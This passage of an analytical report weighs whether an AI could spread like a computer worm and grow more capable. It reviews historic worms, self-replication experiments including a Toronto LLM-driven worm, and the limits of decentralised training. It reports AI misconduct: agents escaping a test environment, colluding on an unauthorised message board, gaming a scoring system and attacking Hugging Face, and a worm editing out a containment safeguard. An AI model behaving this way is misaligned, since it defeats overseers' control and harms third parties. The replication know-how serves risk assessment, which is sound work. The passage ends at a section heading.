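Thirteen of the 17 worms on GovAI's list appeared between 1999 and 2004. Only two, WannaCry and NotPetya, appeared after 2008, both in 2017. The list comes from the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, who included a worm only if a public source put its damage above $800 million. Halstead and Righetti distrust many of these damage figures, but they accept that the decline is real because they have found no reason to think that the exaggeration changed over time.

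The report attributes the decline of worms mainly to better security. Most early worms travelled by email, and in 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that blocked more than 90 per cent of unwanted email by the following year. It also began issuing software fixes on a regular schedule in 2003. A change to the default settings of Windows XP in 2004 raised the share of users with up-to-date software from 5 to 90 per cent. Worms also became harder to write. In one sample of malicious programs that the report cites, the average work needed to write one rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018.

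Attackers may also have found worms less attractive. Conficker drew so much attention that the criminals behind it never used it for a major attack. WannaCry, which North Korea apparently released to make money, collected only about $250,000, while a targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank brought North Korea $81 million. If motives explain part of the decline in large worms, the decline is weaker evidence that such worms have become difficult to make. An AI seeking computing power would have less reason than a thief to prefer a few rich victims.

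### WannaCry, NotPetya and the shortage of powerful flaws

Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to a major worm today is the shortage of "elite exploits". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and an elite one works on more than ten million systems, gives extensive control over them and requires no action from their users. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one. Because security has improved, an attacker would now probably have to combine three or four exploits to do what a single one did in 2017.

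The US National Security Agency spent nearly a year developing an elite exploit called EternalBlue and used it secretly for at least five years. In April 2017, a group known as the Shadow Brokers published it. The WannaCry worm used it in May, and NotPetya, the work of Russian hackers, used it in June. No such worms had appeared for almost nine years before the leak, and two appeared within about ten weeks after it, which is good evidence that the shortage of exploits had been holding attackers back.

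It is less clear why the shortage affected states. Halstead and Righetti suggest that North Korea and Russia may have been unable to develop elite exploits, or may have had their own and kept them for espionage. They consider such exploits scarce in either case. Even after the leak, as far as they know, no criminal group or lone hacker produced a comparably damaging worm in the months before most owners installed the patch, so building the rest of the worm must take considerable skill too.

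WannaCry infected only about 230,000 of the roughly 400 million systems that were vulnerable before Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. By the time of the attack in May, fewer systems were vulnerable because many owners had installed the patch. A researcher also found a kill switch in the code, which halted the attack after seven hours. Slammer reached nearly all its targets in a small fraction of that time, so its speed is not typical even of worms that spread without human help.

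NotPetya infected about 670,000 machines, although this figure relies on one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine. It entered organisations through Ukrainian accounting software and then spread within their networks, but not from one network to another. It could use passwords from infected machines to enter others that had Microsoft's patch, so the number of machines with a single flaw did not strictly limit its spread. The structure of the networks limited it more than the number of unpatched machines did.

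### What newer AI models may change

If elite exploits are the main obstacle, an AI that could develop them would make large worms much easier to produce. Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, about this possibility. Only 21 people took part in July and August 2025, and 17 in December 2025 and January 2026. Only four of the 17 were experts.

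Respondents considered a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if this ability were widely available. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029.

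Both rounds of the survey took place before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, when the leading models were good at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits for them. According to Halstead and Righetti, models became dramatically better at writing exploits in 2026 with Mythos, and both forecasts now look conservative. When they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, so they did not think AI had reached the level in their scenario. But they found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of the same ability, with no safeguards, would reach it. This is a cautious judgement rather than a test result, because they had not studied in depth how well Mythos writes exploits.

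The same ability would help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them. According to the report, the overall effect is uncertain and likely to change over time. In the logistic model, each new exploit adds machines that a worm can reach, and each repair removes some. Neither relieves the congestion that slowed Slammer.

The first premise is therefore well supported for small, fixed programs, which can reach most of the machines open to them within minutes. It is much weaker as a claim about how much computing power an AI could seize. If each machine counts as one processor, the 75,000 machines Slammer infected would have increased the computing power of Yudkowsky's thousand-processor AI about 75 times, far short of the 10,000 times in his example. An AI that kept finding new flaws could repeatedly increase the number of machines open to it, but a worm that had to carry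 a language model would be vastly larger than any of the worms measured here.

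## Experiments with AI systems that copy themselves to other machines

The second premise of the argument is that an AI system can spread the way a worm does, carrying everything it needs to run. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long. At two bytes per weight, a language model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes, more than 140 million times as much. It also needs a powerful graphics processor to run at a useful speed. Several teams have nevertheless got models of roughly this size to copy themselves to other computers. Their results are evidence about how far such systems can spread and, to a lesser extent, about whether they become more capable as they spread.

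### Copying to a machine that is already open

Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 AI systems at Fudan University in Shanghai (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). Each system consisted of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that lets a model type commands, see the results and plan its next step. The researchers told each system to replicate itself, without explaining how, and gave it ten trials. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of the model and its harness ended up running on the target machine and answering messages. Eleven of the 32 systems replicated themselves, and the smallest successful models had only about 14 billion weights. In the group's earlier paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), one system succeeded in 50 per cent of its trials and another in 90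 per cent.

In the Fudan trials, the AI systems already had access to the target, a simulated machine on a laboratory server. A worm has to find its own targets and get into them before copying itself, so the trials tested only the last of these steps.

The experiments also could not have shown a rise in capability, because Pan and colleagues define self-replication as making a copy with the same functionality as the original. They did find that more capable systems were better at copying themselves. The success rate rose from 10 to 70 per cent as models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion weights, and no system succeeded unless its model scored above 39 on LiveBench, a general test of ability. The argument from worms, however, requires that copying make systems more capable.

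The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got more modest results from RepliBench, which tests parts of self-replication separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. In one task, a system has to buy computing time from a cloud provider. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups.

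Scores on RepliBench have risen quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 task groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. But a system that does well on individual tasks may still fail to copy itself. If copying required four steps, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success, it would succeed only about 13 per cent of the time. The models were also better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running, and the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

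The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats the Fudan study as weak evidence that current systems can replicate on their own and the original RepliBench results as weak evidence that they can't. It therefore calls the ability "speculative". The results probably conflict largely because Fudan gave its systems the access that RepliBench required them to obtain. The review's stronger criticism is that neither study showed a system replicating repeatedly, without help, past a realistic series of obstacles. Two experiments published in May and June 2026 come closer to showing this.

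### A chain of copies

Air and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, had models break into a machine before copying anything to it. They counted a run as successful if the model broke in and installed a complete copy of a model and its harness, and the copy then answered requests. The Qwen models, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes, copied themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, so Claude and GPT installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

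| Model doing the copying | Release | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | not given | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
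| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and its success rate is 7 per cent if refusals count as failures. But Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, so any low score here may soon be out of date.

In the best result in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 left behind copies of another model rather than itself, and that model succeeds at the same task less than a quarter as often. If a system spread like this, the number of machines would grow, but the typical copy would be less capable than the original system. A leading commercial model would need to obtain its own weights before it could copy itself.

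Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs against the first target. Its copies succeeded in 9 per cent of runs against a second target, and copies of those copies succeeded in 6 per cent against a third. They concluded that the copies mostly kept the original's abilities. Each target had a different weakness, so the success rate may have fallen because the later targets were harder, rather than because the copies were worse. There was no sign that later copies were better.

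In a final demonstration, the team gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada and then left it alone. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The team then ended the experiment, though the last copy was working and could have continued. Because every copy ran its own model on its own machine, this is the clearest evidence so far that an AI system can copy everything it needs to run.

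The experiment made self-copying easy. The team had set up each machine so that the model would find the next target, and each target had one simple weakness and no defences. Each copy made only one more, so the copies formed a chain and didn't multiply as a worm does. If a system has a low success rate, such a chain usually ends unless the system can retry after a failure. At a success rate of 19 per cent, a hundred copies with one attempt each would produce 19 new ones, those would produce about four, and the spread would soon end.

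In all these tests, researchers told the systems to copy themselves or gave them tasks that amounted to it. It is less clear whether a model would copy itself on its own initiative. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of spontaneous attempts, but Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when put under operational pressure. The second premise concerns only what a system can do, so it doesn't depend on whether a model would copy itself unprompted, and a person could tell it to do so anyway.

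### The Toronto worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built that keeps trying to copy itself to other machines. The team worked mainly at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge, and its preprint is still under peer review. Unlike a conventional worm, this one uses a language model to work out how to attack each machine. The developer published the model in 2025, and the team used it unmodified. It fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

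The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days each time. They had given every machine at least one weakness, either a documented software flaw or a common setup mistake. Because the worm could alter its own program, they didn't trust its logs and counted a machine as infected only if an independent check confirmed it.

On average, the worm identified the weaknesses of 31.3 of the 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 (70 per cent of the network) and started new copies on 20.4 (62 per cent). The preprint's figure of 73.8 per cent for control of the network is a share of the 31.3 machines, not of all 33. The longest line of copies in each run averaged 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven.

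Guan and colleagues report that 44 per cent of the worm's individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Their counts for each machine add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34 per cent, perhaps because the higher figure leaves out attempts that never identified the weakness. Success varied by machine, from 15 of 15 attempts on one to 1 of 54 on another. The worm still reached most of the network because other copies tried again after a failure. In about two-thirds of the failures to take control, the model chose a suitable approach but made a mistake in carrying it out, so a model that wrote more reliable code would probably spread faster.

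Much of the worm's success came from its harness, the software that divided the work into stages, kept a record of what the copies had learned, and gave the model relevant technical advice. The model made frequent errors when it installed its own copies, so the researchers wrote conventional software to do most of the installation and left the model to solve any remaining problems. With these tools, the worm started a copy on 88 per cent of the machines it controlled.

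The main experiments didn't test whether the worm could run its model on the machines it seized, although the abstract describes it as doing so. The team had 30 graphics processors and ran all 15 networks at once, so a shared pool of processors outside the networks ran the model for every copy. The researchers tested that ability separately, on five machines with their own graphics processors, after giving the worm administrator access. In 22 of 32 attempts, it got a working model and a copy of itself running on the new machine. The results make a self-sufficient worm credible, but no single run showed a worm breaking into machines and relying entirely on their processors.

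### Half of a small network in five days

The worm took about five days to reach half of the network, or 16 to 17 machines, while Slammer reached tens of thousands in less than ten minutes. It was slower mostly because it had to call its model hundreds of times per target to examine the machine, form a plan and write code, whereas Slammer sent the same few hundred bytes to every address. Guan and colleagues note that the slower spread gives defenders more time than a conventional worm would, though they expect this advantage to shrink as models and processors become more efficient.

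Over five days, the number of machines rose from one to 16, roughly in a straight line at first and then levelling off, without the exponential start of logistic growth. Four doublings in five days average 30 hours each, but that average is a poor basis for estimating the worm's growth rate on the internet because the doublings did not come at regular intervals.

The design of the experiment may explain the straight line. The shared pool could handle only about ten requests at a time for each network, so new copies may have divided up a fixed supply of computing power instead of adding to it. The worm also tended to take the easy machines first, which left it with those where it usually failed. And a network of 33 machines allows only about five doublings, too few to reveal much about growth on a larger network. A worm that gained processors as it spread might spread faster than the timings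 suggest. One that started on a single processor and had to wait for more might spread more slowly, as the researchers warn.

On a real network, the supply of suitable processors would matter more than the number of computers. The Toronto worm can use an ordinary machine to reach others, but it has to send that machine's requests to a copy with a large graphics processor. Guan and colleagues estimate from sales figures that the chipmaker NVIDIA shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors in four years, most of them big enough to run the worm's model. This estimate does not measure how many of those processors a worm could get into.

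### Are real networks harder?

Network defenders could fairly object that the tests were too easy. Every machine in the Toronto experiment had a weakness and could contact every other, and none ran antivirus software or any other active defence. Companies patch many of their machines, divide their networks into separate parts and monitor them for unusual activity. If most of a worm's attacks fail, they have many chances to notice it.

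Guan and colleagues accept these limits but reply that they designed the network to test only whether the model could work out how to enter an unfamiliar machine. They took the planted weaknesses from public catalogues of flaws and techniques that real attackers use, and they argue that many companies still maintain their systems poorly. They also deliberately left out features that would have hidden the worm, so a hostile version might be harder to spot. Their central finding is that a worm can combine machine reasoning, replication and stolen computing power into a process that sustains itself, and they argue that this doesn't depend on the details of the network.

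These experiments are good evidence that an AI worm is possible, but they don't show that one would spread at the measured speeds. If only one machine in twenty had a weakness the worm could use, it would have to examine about twenty machines, with many calls to the model for each, to find one it had a chance of taking over. The Slammer worm could spread quickly even though nearly all its attempts failed, because each took a fraction of a millisecond. Scarce targets would slow an AI worm that spends hours on each machine far more than they slowed Slammer, unless it could quickly tell which machines were likely to be vulnerable.

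### Adapting to a target and gaining capability

The Toronto worm's program changed as it spread, though the model's weights did not. Several times a new copy failed to start, and the copy that had launched it found the cause and edited the program until it worked. The researchers had not asked for this. Some of the edits removed a safeguard against accidental launches outside the laboratory, but the main barriers around the experiment, which the worm could not alter, held.

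A better harness can make a model more capable even if its weights stay fixed. The worm is evidence of this, because models of its size had seemed too weak in earlier evaluations to pose a serious threat of this kind. AISI found a similar effect in software engineering, where in late 2024 the best harnesses raised the average success rate on a standard test by almost 40 per cent. A worm could therefore make itself more capable by writing itself a much better harness.

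The edits in the Toronto experiment were much more modest. In these edits, the worm adapted by using abilities it already had to get past an obstacle on a particular machine. A more capable worm would also succeed elsewhere, at tasks that the original fails under the same conditions. Researchers could test for this by releasing the original worm and a fifth-generation copy into two identical new networks and seeing which did better. The team's main results are counts of the machines the worm reached, and they don't compare early copies with late ones.

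A less clear-cut case involves three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The harness gave the model published information about the flaws, and the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. In one sense this information expanded the range of tasks the worm could do, but the model's ability to read and apply instructions had not changed. A large enough library of such information could blur this distinction, although in this experiment the new knowledge came from people.

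An accident in another run shows that a system can spread much faster without becoming more capable. The researchers mistakenly packaged the worm with a file containing the administrator passwords for the whole test network. The copies found the passwords, shared them and took over machines far faster than in any normal run. After 80 hours the team shut down what it thought was every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through much of the network again. Guan and colleagues left this run out of their results. An observer who saw only the number of infected machines might have concluded that the worm had suddenly become much more intelligent.

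Even under a generous definition of capability, these changes are not a step towards an intelligence explosion, because learning to start on one more type of machine does not make a program better at designing its successor. The experiments partly support the second premise, because AI systems can now copy a working model from one vulnerable machine to another without help. Each new copy took most of an hour or longer to make, and the copies were not designed to do AI research.

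### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of AI systems attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal security test escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

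The agents were running in separate test environments during an evaluation, so their large number is not in itself evidence of self-replication. They did become more effective as a group. Greenblatt writes that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test, and that they then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it. A trick one agent discovers can help hundreds of others, but sharing it does not make the underlying model more capable. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a single research model that was already "highly capable" when the test began.

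## What extra machines buy: more copies or a better model

The argument's third premise is that seizing machines makes an AI system more capable. The system could use the machines to run more copies of its current model or pool them to train a better one. Running more copies is fairly easy but may add little capability. A better model could add a great deal, but computers scattered across the internet are badly suited to training one.

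### Four chimps and one human

Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario has an AI take control of ten million processors, but he doubted that numbers alone would make it more intelligent. A human skull has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, he wrote, but four chimps do not match one human, and 60 squirrels do not match one chimp. A thousand scientists might between them read every paper in a field and discuss them, but he thought they would not match one mind that had read all the papers and could connect their contents directly. This is because conversation carries much less information than the connections inside a brain. He added that if dividing a mind into parts worked better, evolution would have given people several small brains instead of one large one.

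A troop of chimps can have as much total brain as a human and still be unable to do what the human does. This comparison with humans can't show what a larger chimp brain would achieve because, as Yudkowsky accepted, chimp and human brains also differ in design. In his scenario, if each of the ten million processors ran a separate copy of the AI, they would resemble the troop of chimps. To get the benefit of one larger mind, the AI would have to connect the machines closely enough for them to work as a unit.

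The opposing view is that many coordinated copies form a more capable whole. Yudkowsky mentions one of the best pieces of evidence for this, which is that agriculture changed history by supporting more people, without making anyone's brain larger. No individual could make a modern computer chip from raw materials, but a society of people with ordinary brains does it every day. Copies of an AI might also cooperate better than people, since they can exchange complete records of their work and have no careers to protect. But they share the same blind spots and still communicate mostly in text.

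Both views are right about some tasks. A group achieves more than any member could alone when it can divide the work, has a member who can do each part, and can recognise a good result. Adding members does not help with a step that none of them can do.

### More speed is not more intelligence

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, which is faster computing, from an intelligence explosion, which is better thinking. The distinction applies to seized machines too. He considers an agent that speeds up while its surroundings do not. The agent can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it receives less new information per hour of its own thought. He suspects that extra thinking can get only so much out of limited information. Suppose an AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person but has to wait a week for the result of an experiment. It has the equivalent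 of 19 years to plan the next experiment, but it learns nothing more from the current one until the week is over.

Hutter also asks whether, if two programs always give the same answers, the faster one is more intelligent. He points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. But he does not think the boundary between speed and intelligence is sharp.

Seizing more machines may not make an individual copy faster. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it must finish each token before starting the next. A million computers therefore can't write one train of thought a million times as fast. In October 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which its researchers ran a model with 26 billion weights on 15 Android TV boxes. Each box held two layers of the model (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier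 seules*, 2026), so every token had to pass through all 15. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the boxes cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate a page of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. Another 15 boxes could run a second copy, but it would be just as slow.

### Many attempts at one problem

Extra copies can still solve more problems by making more attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The Toronto researchers reported a 44 per cent success rate for their worm's attempts to take control of a machine. With that value of p, three attempts all fail about 18 per cent of the time (0.56³), so at least one succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 99.7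 per cent. Someone who saw only the final results might think the model had improved greatly.

Under this formula, a large botnet helps most when success is possible but very rare. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a single copy will almost certainly fail, but a million copies have a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If p is zero, the chance remains zero for any number of copies.

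Copies of one model are also unlikely to fail independently. Suppose that every copy misunderstands the problem on 30 per cent of tasks, and that each attempt succeeds 63 per cent of the time on the rest. The average success rate is still 44 per cent, but three attempts succeed on only 66 per cent of tasks, compared with 82 per cent if failures were independent, and no number of attempts can raise the figure above 70. A system could reduce shared errors by giving its copies different instructions or by using several models, but this would not help if they all lacked an ability the task requires.

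The replication tests of 2025 and 2026 show that repeated attempts can help a lot, but not always. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on RepliBench when the measure was at least one success in ten attempts. If each independent attempt has only a 7 per cent chance of success, ten attempts have about an even chance of producing at least one, so a model could do this well while failing more than nine times in ten. In the Toronto tests, only one in 54 attempts on the most resistant machine succeeded. If that rate is typical of the machine, three attempts on it have about a 5 per cent chance of producing at least one success, far below the 82 per cent that the average success rate suggests.

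A system also has to know which attempt succeeded. This is easy when a copy tries to start itself on another computer, because the new copy either responds or doesn't. Many questions have no such test. The copies might then vote, but voting makes a group more reliable than its members only if they are right more often than not. Suppose the question is yes or no and each copy independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A majority vote among three copies is right 65 per cent of the time, and among 101 copies about 98 per cent of the time. If each copy is right only 44 per cent of the time, those figures fall to 41 and 11 per cent.

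### Copies that share what they learn

A team whose members learn from one another can do better than the same number working separately. Anthropic also tested whether AI models could spread across a network of eight simulated Android devices, and in some trials let later copies use what earlier ones had learned, without training the model further. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Anthropic sprawdzał, czy AI może zainfekować sprzęty domowe*, a Polish account of the study, reports that the success rate for installing a copy rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones.

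This is better evidence for the third premise than a count of infected machines, because the later copies did something more reliably than the first. But the gain was modest and limited to one narrow job. If a single attempt succeeds 45 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70 per cent with two independent attempts and 83 per cent with three. The inherited experience therefore helped at most about as much as two extra attempts would have.

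Copies that share their findings can spread a discovery very quickly, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did through a common message board. But the amount each copy has to read grows with the team. If each of ten copies writes a 1,000-token report for all the others, every copy has 9,000 tokens to read. With a thousand copies, each has almost a million. A large team therefore has to summarise and select, and a poor summary may leave out the one report that mattered. Human organisations have the same problem and still get a great deal done, so the reading load limits the gain from extra copies but doesn't eliminate it.

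Extra copies could also do AI research if the model is already good enough for it. But the system would have to train a new model to get one more capable than the one it started with.

### Why training is hard to spread out

Machines making separate attempts need little contact, but machines training a model all contribute to a single set of weights. Each chip processes a batch of data, calculates a small change to the weights and shares it with all the other chips before moving on. This happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. A home computer has too little memory for this work and a slow connection, and it may hold up the other machines.

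Memory limits which machines can take part. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. A good home graphics card might have 16 gigabytes, so at least 125 such cards would have to share one copy of the weights. Training needs considerably more memory, because the machines also have to store the proposed change to each weight and a record of earlier changes.

Splitting a model across machines works well enough for running it. In *Petals*, the programmer Simon Willison describes trying a system of that name in 2023, which divides a language model among volunteers. He downloaded an 8-gigabyte part of a 352-gigabyte model and was able to use the whole model. If every part is that size, one copy requires 44 volunteers. New Atlas reports that a more recent system ran a 120-billion-weight model on at most four computers, but they were on the same local network.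 In both systems, a copy stops running if one machine leaves and no other has the same part.

Synchronisation is a problem because one slow laptop can delay a million other machines if all of them have to finish each step before any can start the next. This is less of a problem in a data centre, where the chips are nearly identical and rarely fail. Home computers have different processors, and their owners play games on them and switch them off at night.

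The most serious obstacle is bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second. Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, argues that this obstacle can be overcome, but its *Decentralized Training Looms* puts the bandwidth between computers on the internet at 100 to 1,000 times less than inside a data centre. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, works through an example in which a model with 671 billion weights, like the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, is trained over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Exchanging one complete set of changes to the weights would take about eight days, and training would require 235,000 exchanges, so the whole process would take about 5,000 years.

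Moving data is difficult even for companies with the best equipment. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that it limits training inside data centres beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4, a leading model released by xAI in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Data centres can therefore handle training runs about 40 times larger than Grok 4's before data movement limits them, while home computers reach that limit almost immediately.

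### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each group of machines keeps its own copy of the model and trains it on different data for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then share the total change each has made, combine these changes, and start again from the same weights. With 500 steps between exchanges, they communicate 500 times less. In Epoch AI's example, this would reduce the 5,000 years to ten. Sending each number in these changes with 4 bits instead of 32 would reduce that to about 15 months.

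Later methods send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round, or send one part of the model while the machines keep training the other parts. These methods make training less efficient because the copies drift apart between exchanges and compression discards information. Epoch AI reports that dividing the work among eight groups affects the result as much as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty keeps growing in the same way, 10,000 groups would need about six times as many operations as a single data centre to train an equally good model. This estimate extrapolates far beyond eight groups, so the true penalty could be smaller or larger.

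Google's newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), also handles machines that fail. Groups of chips train at their own pace while a central program merges whatever changes have arrived. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, which means one fails every 26 seconds. The new method, with eight groups, spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for conventional training that could continue without the failed chips.

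The same researchers tested what happens when extra machines join for part of a training run, which is close to what a spreading program would need. They quadrupled the number of groups for half of the work, and the run took 38 per cent less time. Perfect use of the extra machines would have saved 37.5 per cent, so the method used almost all of their capacity. This is strong evidence that training can absorb new machines as they arrive. But the largest model they trained had only nine billion weights, the groups of chips differed in speed by less than a third, and the central program ran on dependable computers. A botnet's machines would be less uniform, and its central program would have to run on a computer that someone might switch off.

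### The largest runs over the internet

"Decentralised training" can refer to very different projects. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates companies that link several of their own data centres from communities that train a model over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run of the first kind, using ten gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Those sites would be enormous and built for the purpose, so the plan's feasibility is little evidence that home computers could train a model together.

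The largest community run trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on computers belonging to people who could join and leave as they wished (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The table compares it with two earlier internet runs and two models that organisations trained in data centres. The number of operations is a rough estimate, calculated as six per weight for each token of training text. MMLU is a set of exam questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

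| Model | Where trained | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| K2 Diamond | data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
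| LLaMA-2-70B | data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as data-centre models of its size on some tests and slightly worse on others. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that it may have benefited from better training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. One of those data-centre models, LLaMA-2-70B, dates from 2023, and training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the operations that Epoch estimates for Grok 4.

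Each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, which are among NVIDIA's most powerful data-centre processors, so these weren't home computers. In each round, up to 20 participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging changes. Based on the batch sizes in the paper, the whole run would have taken about 80 days with the average of 16.9 participants.

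Even the 70 seconds may be hard to reproduce on an ordinary connection. Each participant's contribution came to about two gigabytes after compression, and everyone downloaded everyone else's, so each of the 20 participants downloaded about 37 gigabytes. At the paper's stated limit of 500 megabits a second per participant, that would take ten minutes. The limit may have applied to each of a participant's eight processors, which would roughly explain the difference from 70 seconds. The traffic also grows with the number of participants. With a million participants, each would have to download two million gigabytes a round, so a network of that size would have to merge the contributions in stages.

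*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a larger model than Covenant-72B, with 107 billion weights, over a one-gigabit-per-second network, about 17 times the upload speed in Epoch AI's example. According to *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), a Fair Observer opinion piece in favour of decentralised training, Pluralis trained an eight-billion-weight model in June 2026 on thousands of graphics processors of different kinds, including gaming devices. That run resembles a botnet more closely than Covenant-72B does, but its model had a ninth as many weights.

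Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't prevent much larger training runs over the internet. These runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the leading models. Epoch AI still doubts that they will catch up this decade, because their organisers are unlikely to gather enough computing power. That obstacle would be smaller for a program that seizes computers, since it wouldn't have to recruit volunteers. But its technical problems would be worse than those of the successful projects, which could choose participants with suitable equipment and pay them to stay.

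### A million home computers

Copying one terabyte of weights at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. If each machine sends the model to one other machine at a time, the number of copies doubles every 22 hours, and a million copies take about 18 days. File-sharing programs are faster because they pass on each piece as soon as it arrives. If a program had already seized the million machines, this method could in principle give all of them the model in little more than 22 hours. That is still more than a hundred times as long as the Slammer worm took to reach most of its targets.

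Training a better model takes far longer than copying an existing one. Suppose a program seizes a million home graphics cards and each sustains 10¹³ operations a second. A new gaming card can do more than this at its peak, but many cards are older and their owners also want to use them. Together the cards perform 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4 would take about 580 days. If communication, failures and waiting cut the rate to a tenth, the same training would take about 16 years.

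Assuming a tenth is not too pessimistic. If 125 cards share each copy of a trillion-weight model, a million cards make up 8,000 groups. Epoch AI extrapolates a sixfold penalty for about that many groups, which would raise the 580 days to about nine and a half years. This excludes the time that cards within a group lose waiting for one another, and those cards have to communicate at every step.

The network would also be larger than any that volunteers have assembled. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on donated computers, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about a quarter of the speed in this example. Epoch AI calculates that a network running at Folding@home's peak speed could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is enough for a model of GPT-4's generation, but only 1/25 of the computation used to train Grok 4. Folding@home's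 job was also easier, because its computers could work on separate simulations without sharing a set of weights.

### Going after data centres

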